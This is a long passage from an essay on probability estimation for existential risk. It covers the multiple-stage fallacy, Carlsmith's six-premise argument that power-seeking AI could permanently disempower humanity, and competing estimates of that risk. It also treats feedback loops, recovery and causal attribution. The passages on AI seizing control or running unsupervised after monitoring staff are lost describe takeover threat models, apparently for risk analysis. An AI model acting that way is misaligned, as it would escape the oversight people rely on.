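The standard example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

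By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. Yudkowsky thinks Silver went wrong on the last two stages, because a candidate who had already passed four was probably much stronger than Silver's model assumed. He doesn't fault Silver for the low forecast in August 2015, since Trump surprised many people.

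Replacing the 25% with 75% raises the forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%, so correcting this mistake alone would not have made Trump's win look likely. The correction may even be too large, because the market price in March reflected details of the race that nobody could have known in August.

Yudkowsky identifies several mistakes that can combine. Even people who know they should assume the earlier steps have happened change their minds less than they would if they saw those steps happen. They may also overlook other ways to reach a stage. Trump, for instance, won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. A sceptic who wants a low answer will also be tempted to add stages.

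People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. To match the market, Silver would have needed something like 80% for the fifth stage and 90% for the sixth, which would have sounded overconfident in advance. The effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose the right probability for an outcome is 90% and an analyst splits it into 24 equally likely steps. Each step then needs a probability of about 99.6%. An analyst who never goes above 95% will get at most 29% for the outcome.

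### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way. His other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can multiply badly but that the method is sound.

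He had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He had also considered physical revival as an alternative to a computer simulation of the brain, and put its chance of success below 0.1%. He hoped cryonics would work, so he did not want a low answer, and before building the model he had set a probability above which he would sign up. But he accepted that it is hard to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened, and admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they made failure 75% likely.

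Kaufman points out that businesses often predict how many potential customers will complete a purchase by estimating the share who get through each stage, which he says works much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison supports an escalation model less than it seems to, because a business can check its estimates against thousands of customers. He makes a stronger point that Silver's forecast and one blog post aren't enough to show whether splitting an estimate into steps usually helps or hurts, and he asked for more examples. Nobody seems to have collected enough to settle the question.

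Another defence of splitting into steps comes from geopolitical forecasting. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an experienced forecaster wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and to raise their forecasts too far after a suggestive first event, such as a clash that might lead to war. Working through the steps that would still have to follow usually brings the forecast down. Overreacting to a first event is a serious danger in an escalation model, which starts with one. However, the forecaster's own chains had at most four steps, so this experience is weak evidence about chains of eight or ten.

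### Experiments on splitting and detail

Psychologists have tested how the description of a set of possibilities changes the probabilities people give. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed participants a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants attributed about 8% of failures to the seventh.

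Other participants saw the diagram without three of the named branches. The first group had given those three about 39% of failures, so the share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%. It rose to only 14%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing. So an analyst who adds a branch for "other routes" to an escalation tree will probably give it too little weight.

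The same experiments showed that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain such results in *Support Theory*. They propose that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a level of support, s, which depends on the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

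If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂),

because naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. In one study, students estimated the probability that a death in the United States was due to various causes. They gave natural causes 58% on average. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%.

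Listing many routes to the same outcome can push an estimate too high, which is the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy. An analyst who lists ten separate routes from an AI attack to extinction and gives each 2%, which may look cautious, gets a total of 20%, even if they would have given 3% to extinction overall. In a simpler example from Kaufman, someone who gives a 50% chance to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China is inconsistent unless the two wars would always happen together.

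Detail can also make a chain of events seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda to 142 students. About 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

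Tversky and Kahneman also tested professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave 0.14% on average. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations, and gave 0.47%, even though this outcome can't be more likely than the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, just as a cyberattack supplies a reason for a war. A direct estimate of an escalation story may therefore be too high, and multiplying the conditional probabilities of its steps is one way to correct it.

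None of these experiments asked people to estimate a long chain of conditional probabilities and multiply them, so they don't provide a correction factor for a staged model. They do show that the form of the question can change an answer by a factor of three, and that the change can go in either direction.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI is a good test case because people with very different views have estimated the same steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It considers systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. The argument has six premises, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true.

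Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares gave his own numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, using a slightly different idea of which systems are dangerous. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports their median estimates from May 2023.

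| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
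| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

Carlsmith himself named three ways that splitting his argument into premises could bias the answer: he might not have updated enough on the earlier premises, the answer might depend on the number of premises, and the conclusion could be true even if a premise was false. He accepted the third and said he would add a percentage point or two for it. He also argued that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to be true. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10% in a short note, without giving a reason.

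In the draft report's discussion, Carlsmith doubted that scenarios outside the six premises made up more than half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most double his 5%, so they can't explain most of the gap between his estimate and Soares's.

Soares suspects that the number of steps largely determined the 5%. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so n steps will produce an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and 5% lies between them. He also argues that the later conditional probabilities should be close to 100%. If the first few stages that someone named in advance have already happened, the reasoning behind them probably holds for the rest. Past a certain point, splitting the argument further should barely lower the overall probability.

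He tested his own answers for this bias and found some. His answers for three broader steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, while his answers for the six steps multiply to 69%. The six-step answers imply about 90% for each of the last two broad steps, whereas he gave 95% when estimating them directly. The drop is small, but he was trying to avoid the fallacy.

Carlsmith also tried a three-step version. His probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% multiply to 4.6%, slightly below his six-step result, so merging the steps did not raise his estimate. This is weak evidence of consistency, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises and deliberately tried to make his numbers agree.

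In his replies to Soares, he argued that some claims really do consist of many parts. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should have a tiny probability, and multiplication is the right way to calculate it. The skill is in dividing an argument into the parts it really has. If Trump's ability as a campaigner would get him through every stage, that ability should be a premise, just as a shared cause should go at the root of the tree.

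The superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith mainly about the last three premises. Their answers to the first three multiply to 42% and his to 21%, while their answers to the last three multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. Their 5% for disempowerment reflects a view that people would contain the damage, which a preference for moderate numbers doesn't explain. Their 40% for the last premise is partly a moral judgement, as Carlsmith notes, and using his 95% instead would raise their overall product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

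Their estimate for all six premises together was 1%, about five times the product of their medians. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce such a gap, but it can also appear when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions. The first gives 50% and 4%, the second gives 4% and 50%, and the third gives 5% and 5%. Multiplying each forecaster's two answers gives 2%, 2% and 0.25%, with a median of 2%. The median answer to each question is 5%, and multiplying those medians gives 0.25%, an eighth of the median product. An analyst looking for bias should compare each person's product with the same person's direct estimate.

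### A five-step argument for low risk

A more recent dispute concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, at 2.6%. Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the estimate. Harms sets out its five steps, which come to these probabilities when worded as steps towards catastrophe:

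- People build superintelligent AI agents: 90%.
- Ordinary training fails to align them with human interests: 30%.
- More sophisticated methods also fail: 30%.
- Nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss: 40%.
- The systems are able to kill or disempower everyone: 80%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, arguing that the steps were explicitly conditional and that failure at one did not make failure at the next almost certain. By contrast, a candidate who had passed three of Silver's stages would probably have passed them all. The blogger also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake when an argument depends on many probabilities and they forget to multiply them.

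Harms replies that stating the condition isn't enough. Bentham's Bulldog had justified the moderate numbers partly by taking an "outside view" of each step, which means relying on general experience instead of the details of the case. Harms illustrates the problem by splitting survival into years. If humanity has survived superintelligent AI until, say, 2093, a 99% chance of surviving that year too sounds reasonable, but a hundred such years give a 63% chance of extinction. Each number seems sensible from the outside view, but the total depends on how finely the analyst divides the century.

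He also lists missing routes, including gradual disempowerment and a single hostile system that overpowers many friendly ones. Another is misuse by people, which Bentham's Bulldog had estimated separately at 8%. Anyone who reads the 2.6% as the total risk from AI would miss this risk, which is three times as large.

The third step looks the most vulnerable to bias. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably a hard problem, so more sophisticated methods are likelier to fail too. Doubling the step's probability to 60% raises the total to 5.2%. The same difficulty might also make warning signs harder to read. If the chance that nobody shuts the systems down therefore rises from 40% to 60% as well, the total becomes 7.8%. Fuller conditioning could plausibly triple the estimate, but would not bring it close to the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares express. Most of the disagreement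 with them is about how AI systems will behave.

### Four checks

An analyst can check for this bias by estimating the same risk in a different form. If the estimates disagree, at least one is wrong.

The easiest check is to merge neighbouring steps and estimate them as one. In the opening chain, the steps for war and nuclear exchange multiply to a 1% chance of an exchange after the attack. The analyst should ask somebody who hasn't seen those numbers how likely a nuclear exchange would be after such an attack. If the answer is 4%, that person may have thought of crises that turn nuclear without a conventional war, in which case the chain lacks a branch. Or the 4% may be too high because the story seemed more convincing than it should, as the invasion of Poland did. The reason for the gap matters more than its size, and averaging the two numbers would hide it.

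The analyst can also estimate the probability that extinction does not happen. Asking for it directly rarely reveals much, because people who give an event 5% will usually give its absence 95%. Carlsmith tried rewording all his premises as ways to avoid catastrophe and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares objected that this version has the same structure as the original, because one false premise is enough to avoid the catastrophe. He suggested writing an argument in which survival needs several things to go right. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

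Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. Let x be the chance of survival if at least one is missing, and suppose that having all three guarantees it. Then

P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × x.

If x is 30%, survival has a 46% chance. The 22.5% is therefore a lower limit on the probability of survival, just as the product of Carlsmith's premises is a lower limit on the probability of catastrophe. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers would know only that the risk was between 5% and 77.5%, and would have to estimate what happens in the futures that neither argument covers. Comparing the two arguments is useful for an escalation model because analysts tend to write out the path to extinction in detail and treat survival as the remainder.

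A third check is to reverse the order of conditioning, starting from the probability of extinction and estimating what share of extinctions would follow the chain's path. The opening chain gave one in 50,000 per decade, or about 0.014% over the seven decades to 2100. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction caused by AI at 0.38% by 2100. If the analyst thinks a quarter of those extinctions would begin with an AI-enabled attack and a nuclear war, the reverse estimate is 0.095%, almost seven times the chain's. To reconcile the two estimates, the analyst must raise the probability of a step in the chain, lower the one-quarter share, or reject the superforecasters' figure.

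The last check compares the chained result with a direct forecast of the same outcome. Metaculus has both, but their end points differ. At one point its linked questions implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by at least 95% before 2100, or 3.7% after weighting forecasters by their records. Its direct forecast of human extinction before 2100 was 0.3%. The chained figure was 12 to 40 times the direct one. The multiple-stage fallacy would instead make the chained figure lower than the direct one.

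The linked questions stop at a 95% fall in population, so the chained and direct forecasts don't contradict each other. For both to be right, extinction would have to follow between 2.5% and 8% of such falls. In another reading, the forecasts were 3.5% for a 95% fall and 0.5% for extinction, which implies 14%. Whether that is plausible depends on the cause. A modeller who expects an AI system to keep hunting for survivors should find 14% too low, and so conclude that the direct forecast is too low or the chained one too high. The direct forecast is also weak because nobody would be left to reward a forecaster who correctly predicted extinction.

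The forecasts for AI alone make the inconsistency harder to explain. The chained and direct figures were both about 2%, which implies that almost every 95% fall caused by AI would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. But if the chance of extinction from all causes is 0.5%, somebody must still be alive in 2100 in at least three quarters of the futures in which AI leaves fewer than 5,000. Some of the disagreement may arise because different people answered these questions at different times. An analyst who used one of the figures without checking the others could get an extinction risk four times too high or four times too low.

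## Looking for missing routes, feedback and recovery

Merging steps or reversing their order can show that the probabilities in a tree are inconsistent, but not that an arrow is missing. A one-way chain's estimate will be too low if it leaves out ways in which one disaster makes another worse, and too high if it leaves out repairs and people's efforts to stop the damage.

### Two disasters at once

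*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how one disaster could cause another by ending a safeguard. In its scenario, governments cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere while greenhouse gases keep building up. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. Then a pandemic or nuclear war destroys the capacity to do so. Computer simulations suggest that temperatures would rise by around 2°C per decade, just as the survivors were learning to farm without fuel or fertiliser. A crop that suited a region might fail there a few years later, and the survivors would have no climate forecasts to help them choose another.

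A list of separate hazards would include a pandemic that most communities could recover from and a cooling programme that governments have strong reasons to continue. Neither looks like a path to extinction on its own.

The climate simulations are the best-supported part of the scenario. Baum and colleagues admit that researchers know almost nothing about how a collapsed society would cope, and they present the scenario as a possibility, not a forecast. The first disaster would also have to be enormous. Neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have stopped a broad international programme, because major industrial countries kept their technical capacity. Researchers also disagree about how serious and manageable the sudden warming would be, according to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (SRM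 is solar radiation modification, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight).

Disasters can also partly cancel each other out. After a nuclear war, soot from burning cities would cool the planet and offset some global warming. But the soot would later clear, so survivors might face a sharp drop in temperature followed by a rapid rise.

An escalation model should account for safeguards that work only while people maintain them. Suppose a company controls a dangerous AI system by having staff monitor it around the clock. A war that killed the staff or cut their connection could leave the system running unsupervised. A tree that covers only deliberate release by governments would miss this route from war to loss of control.

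### Damage that builds up before the first event

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

The paper's main example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggling with crises at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

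An analyst could start a tree with this cyberattack, but today's probabilities would be wrong for it. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1% a year for 20 years, and the chance that it leads to war rises steadily from 2% to 20% as trust and reserves run down. The average chance of war given an attack is then 11%, so the chance of war from such an attack over the 20 years is about 2.2%. Using today's 2% would give 0.4%.

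The evidence for this kind of accumulation is mostly indirect. Kasirzadeh cites failures that spread through power grids and financial markets, and COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains worldwide. These cases show that disruption can spread quickly, but not that it becomes permanent. The 2040 scenario also doesn't explain why the survivors of the wars could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, and says that researchers still need to develop and validate models of the feedback involved. The argument is a good reason to estimate each step separately for the early and late years of the period, but it provides no numbers for this.

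### The case against counting hazards one by one

Researchers who study systemic risk, the danger that a whole interconnected system will fail, object to adding up the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics as if they were separate. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues point out that the sources of risk can interact, that local shocks can spread, and that slow stresses can wear down the world's resilience.

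*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt et al., 2025) divides the problem into four parts. A hazard is an event or process that could cause harm, such as a cyberattack. Vulnerability is whatever determines how much harm a hazard does. Amplification is the process that makes the catastrophe larger than the hazard's direct impact. Latent risk comes from something that exists now but becomes dangerous only in certain future conditions. The cooling programme is one example. On this view, hazards as different as a cyberattack and a volcanic eruption can do most of their damage through the same food trade, power supply and institutions.

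There is good evidence for amplification on a small scale. In March 2021 a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Feedback also happens when food prices jump. Some governments restrict exports to protect their own people, which usually pushes prices up further. A one-way chain would show the shortage leading to the restrictions, but not the restrictions worsening the shortage.

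Connections between countries can also reduce harm, since a country whose harvest fails can buy food from others. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. A long record of small shocks that ended well may therefore be a poor guide to large ones.

None of these examples came close to killing a tenth of humanity, so extending them to extinction rests on theory. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, feedback can also dampen a disruption, and the analyst has to establish its direction and strength for each system.

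### People and survivors who stop the chain

The argument that chains overstate the danger starts with people's efforts to stop every step. Engineers restore power, diplomats arrange talks, and neighbours share food. Accounts of escalation tend to include these efforts only when they fail.

Overlooking exits, the ways a chain of events could stop short of extinction, can matter more than overlooking routes because the effects of missing exits multiply. Suppose an analyst misses one exit at each of four steps, and each exit would stop 30% of the chains that reach it. The corrected probability is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of the original estimate. An overlooked route as likely as all the others together would only double the total. The correction for missing exits applies if the analyst built each probability from a list of exits. An expert who judged a step as a whole has probably already allowed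 for unlisted exits.

Survivors also adapt. Baum and colleagues think that even in the double catastrophe, farming communities far from the first disaster would have a chance of surviving. These communities already know how to feed themselves, people farmed by hand for most of history, and food stored in good years could be eaten in bad ones. Baum and colleagues also suggest that the civilisation that followed might be stronger for the experience.

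A disaster could also prompt governments to remove its cause. Hurricane Katrina drew attention to climate change in the United States, and the heat wave and wildfires of 2010 increased Russian support for climate policies. An AI disaster might likewise lead governments to restrict the most dangerous systems. It might also destroy data centres and chip factories, which would slow development whatever governments decided. But alarm can also lead to risky remedies. In the double-catastrophe scenario, extreme weather helps persuade governments to start the cooling programme. A model that includes this effect should have separate branches for stricter safeguards, no change, and a rush to deploy something untested.

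### What humanity's survival so far can show

Humanity has survived every war, plague and famine so far, including those that killed enormous numbers of people. The 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions, spread during the last year of the First World War. Together they are probably the closest modern history has come to a double catastrophe, and the world recovered.

This argument has a weakness, because nobody would be alive to record the opposite result. Suppose two catastrophes struck in the distant past, and the chance of extinction after each was either 1% or 50%. An analyst starts by thinking the two figures equally likely. Humanity had a 98% chance of surviving both catastrophes under the first figure and a 25% chance under the second. The usual calculation lowers the probability of the 50% figure from one half to

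0.25 / (0.25 + 0.98) = 20%.

But anyone who can do the calculation must live in a world that survived, whichever figure is right. If the analyst takes survival as given, the record provides no evidence and the probability stays at one half. Philosophers disagree about whether to do this, since some count our existence as evidence that the world is safer.

The same selection hides some past catastrophes. If half of them ended in extinction, people in surviving worlds would find, on average, half as many in their past as the true rate implies. If 1% did, they would find 99% as many. The distortion is therefore serious only if past catastrophes very often caused extinction. It hides few smaller disasters, so historians can still study how populations recovered from a famine or the fall of a government.

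Changes in technology are a bigger problem for the historical argument. Nobody before 1945 had nuclear weapons, and no past disaster involved an AI system that could act against the survivors. Past collapses were also mostly regional, and Kasirzadeh argues that this makes them a poor guide, because a collapse in one part of today's world could quickly affect the rest.

The record is most useful for catastrophes in which people use AI as a tool, because survivors would mainly face familiar threats such as hunger, disease and violence. Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* is optimistic about scattered groups of survivors, which fits the record. The record is much less reassuring about an AI system that continues to attack.

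### A crisis that can continue

A path through a tree usually includes each step once, but a crisis can last for years and threaten survival in each of them. Suppose that in each year of a crisis, the world has a 50% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of extinction. Otherwise, the crisis continues into the next year with the same odds.

Of 10,000 such crises, 100 end in extinction in the first year, 5,000 end in recovery, and 4,900 continue. Another 49 end in extinction in the second year and 24 in the third. Adding up all the years gives

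0.01 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 0.01 / 0.51 = 1.96%,

or about 2%. A chain that counted only the first year would give 1%.

In general, if x is the yearly chance of extinction and r the yearly chance of recovery, the eventual chance of extinction is

x / (x + r).

With a 90% chance of recovery each year, it is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. The table shows other combinations.

| Yearly chance of recovery | Extinction 0.5% a year | Extinction 1% a year | Extinction 2% a year |
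|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The eventual risk of extinction depends only on the ratio between the yearly chances of recovery and extinction. If those chances are 25% and 1%, doubling the chance of recovery or halving the chance of extinction lowers the eventual risk from 3.8% to 2.0%. An analyst should therefore estimate how fast the world could recover as carefully as how dangerous each year would be. Recovery may be easier to study, because there are records of how long countries took to restore power, food supplies and government after wars.

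If experts were asked for the chance that a crisis ever ends in extinction, their answers already cover all the years, so the analyst should not add the loop. The loop is needed when the estimate covers a fixed period, such as the first year.

The formula assumes that the odds stay the same from year to year, but feedback could change them. If the chance of recovery started at 50% and halved every year, while the annual chance of extinction stayed at 1%, the total chance of extinction would be about 29%. This is an extreme case, because about a quarter of the crises would still be going on after ten years, with almost no chance of recovery. If survivors adapted instead, so that the annual chance of extinction halved every year while the chance of recovery stayed at 50%, the total would be 1.3%. Adaptation after the first year can't bring the total below the first year's 1%, so in this example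 worsening feedback can change the total far more than adaptation can.

Another crisis can follow a recovery. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* represents repeated collapses as a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Its good outcome is a civilisation that spreads far beyond Earth. If the world has a 50% chance after each recovery of becoming permanently safe before the next crisis, the 2% risk from the example leads to an eventual extinction risk of 3.8%. If the chance of becoming safe is only 10%, the eventual risk is 17%. Without a safe state, extinction is certain if the model runs long enough, so a model with a loop needs a safe state or a deadline.

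The choice of model structure can affect an estimate more than the evidence does. Sepulveda-Jimenez compared three kinds of model for the chance that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years, using forecasts from the 2022 tournament to update the estimates. The medians ranged from about 1% to about 49%, almost entirely because of differences between the models. These models cover far longer periods than most escalation models, and the exact range depends on one researcher's assumptions. An analyst should still try both a one-way version and a version with a loop before relying on either.

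### Questions for finding omitted routes

An analyst can put these questions to a finished tree, preferably with somebody who did not help to draw it.

- Which safeguards need constant upkeep, and what happens if the people or machines that maintain them are lost?
- Could a second disaster strike before the world recovers from the first? If it could, how long does the vulnerable period last?
- Does any later event undo repairs or prolong an earlier failure? If so, the tree needs a loop or a separate copy of those steps for each year.
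- Which conditions, such as trust between governments, food reserves or reliance on AI, are likely to be worse by the end of the period?
- What would frightened governments do in response, and could that cause harm of its own?
- Who would try to stop each step, and would they still have what they need?
- Does any step depend on something that an earlier step destroys?
- Who is alive ten years after the last event in the tree, and what could still kill them?
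- Could people go extinct without the first event happening at all?

If the answer to the last question is yes, that risk belongs in the separate term for extinction without an earlier catastrophe, not in the tree.

### A remainder for routes nobody has drawn

Some routes will still be missing after a careful search, and the model should say how much probability they hold. Let k be the chance of extinction, given the catastrophe, through the routes in the tree. Let u be the share of such extinctions that would happen through other routes. Then

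P(E|C) = k / (1 − u).

If k is 1% and u is 40%, the total is about 1.7%. If u is 70%, it is 3.3%.

The analyst could estimate u by asking 20 people to write down the path to extinction they think most likely after the catastrophe. They should not have seen the tree, because people who see a list of named causes give too little weight to the ones left off it. If eight of the paths fit no branch, 40% is a reasonable first estimate. It is probably too low, because people who have read the same books and papers tend to think of the same routes.

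Unknown exits need a similar allowance, which works in the other direction. If the analyst built the step probabilities from listed exits, and thinks that unlisted ones would stop a fifth of the chains that reach extinction in the tree, k falls from 1% to 0.8%. With u still at 40%, P(E|C) is then 1.3%. Suppose the chance of the catastrophe is 5% and the chance of extinction without it is 0.3%. The full estimate is

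0.05 × 1.3% + 0.3% = 0.37%.

An analyst who has already added a term for the chance that the whole model is wrong could count the same omission twice. One solution is to put missing routes and exits in the remainder, and keep the model-error term for a mistaken theory or an arithmetic error. The analyst should also report k and u separately, so that a critic who thinks 40% is too low can change it without redrawing the tree.

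## Using the result to compare causes and interventions

People usually want to use a finished estimate to work out how much risk a particular cause adds and what would reduce it. P(E|C), the chance of extinction given the catastrophe, is not enough to work out either, because worlds that suffer a catastrophe tend to be more dangerous in other ways too.

### How much risk the attack adds

Suppose 30% of possible worlds are tense and 70% are calm. In a tense world, an AI attack has a 20% chance of happening, and the risk of extinction is 4% with an attack and 3% without one. In a calm world, an attack has a 5% chance of happening, and the risk of extinction is 1% with an attack and 0.5% without one. The table covers 200,000 such worlds.

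| | Worlds | Extinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, attack | 12,000 | 480 |
| Tense, no attack | 48,000 | 1,440 |
| Calm, attack | 7,000 | 70 |
| Calm, no attack | 133,000 | 665 |

Extinction follows in 550 of the 19,000 worlds with an attack, or 2.9%, and in 2,105 of the 181,000 without one, or 1.2%. The gap is about 1.7 percentage points. But the attack itself adds only 1 point in a tense world and 0.5 in a calm one, an average of

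0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 points.

The rest of the gap comes from tension. About 63% of the worlds with an attack are tense, compared with 27% of the others.

Jackson and colleagues trace the mathematics of such problems to Judea Pearl, who developed a calculus for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions. In Pearl's notation, P(E|attack) is the risk in worlds where an attack happens, and P(E|do(attack)) is the risk if somebody caused an attack in a world picked at random. Here P(E|attack) is 2.9%, while

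P(E|do(attack)) = 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%,
P(E|do(no attack)) = 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 1.25%,

and the difference is again 0.65 points.

A government that has just suffered an attack should plan around a 2.9% risk of extinction, because the attack is also evidence that the world is tense. A funder deciding whether to prevent attacks needs to know how much prevention would reduce the risk. Of the 550 extinctions that follow an attack, 395 would have happened anyway, so stopping every attack would prevent 155 and lower the total risk by 0.08 percentage points. An analyst who assumed that prevention would avert all 550 would overstate the benefit by a factor of about 3.5.

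This adjustment works only if tension is the only shared cause and the analyst measures it before the attack. An attack raises tension, so comparing worlds that were equally tense afterwards would remove part of the attack's effect. In practice the inputs are mostly expert judgements, so the wording of the question matters. An expert asked "How dangerous is a world in which this attack has happened?" would tend to give the 2.9%. To estimate the attack's effect, the analyst can ask the expert to estimate the risk in one particular world twice, with the attack and with the attack averted.

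A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raised a related problem with baselines. If we were certain to divert any asteroid that threatened the Earth, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be about zero, but that would be no reason to stop preparing to divert them. Similarly, if an escalation model counts a hotline as a working exit, its low estimate is no reason to cut the hotline's budget. The commenter thinks AI has no clean baseline without mitigation, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, and concludes that probabilities are useless here. That conclusion goes too far, because comparing two specified policies, such as keeping the hotline and closing it, doesn't require such a baseline.

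### One extinction with several causes

If an AI attack starts a war that ends in nuclear extinction, an analyst could reasonably list the extinction under AI, war or nuclear weapons. If analysts choose differently, adding up their tables counts the same extinction more than once. Suppose that out of 100 possible extinctions, 40 happen this way, 30 come from a nuclear war in which AI had no part, and 30 come from an AI system that kills everyone without war or nuclear weapons. Separate tables for AI, great-power war and nuclear weapons would each contain 70 extinctions, for a total of 210.

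Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases. Some people who die of heart disease both smoked and had high blood pressure, and reducing either might have saved them, so *The Promise of Prevention* notes that adding the effects of single risk factors will generally overestimate their combined effect. The shares of one disease attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* treats this overlap as useful, because a disease with several causes can be prevented in several ways. Similarly, stopping any one of the attack, the war or the use of nuclear weapons would prevent the 40 extinctions in the chain.

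Shares calculated separately for each cause can fail to add up to their combined share, even when nobody has two risk factors. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their cancer risk and a different 30% have one that triples it. The usual formula attributes 16.7% of cancers to the first exposure and 37.5% to the second, 54.2% in all, but removing both would prevent only about 44%. The formula calculates each share as if the other exposure caused no cancers, which makes the total number of cancers too small and the share too large. Someone who estimates AI's share of extinction risk while ignoring every other threat makes the same mistake.

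The remedy is to measure a cause's contribution counterfactually, as the number of extinctions that would not have happened without it. The joint contribution of several causes is the number that would not have happened if all of them had been absent, not the sum of their separate contributions. Removing AI alone prevents 70 of the 100 extinctions, and removing nuclear weapons alone also prevents 70, but removing both prevents 100. The count may also need a correction for wars that would have started anyway. If 10 of the 40 chains that involve both causes would still have ended in extinction through some other crisis, removing AI prevents 60.

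In a published table, it is better to give each combination of causes its own row. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this for diseases, and its shares sum to 100%. In the example, the rows would be "AI, war and nuclear weapons" (40), "war and nuclear weapons without AI" (30) and "AI alone" (30). Readers who care about one cause can add up the rows that contain it.

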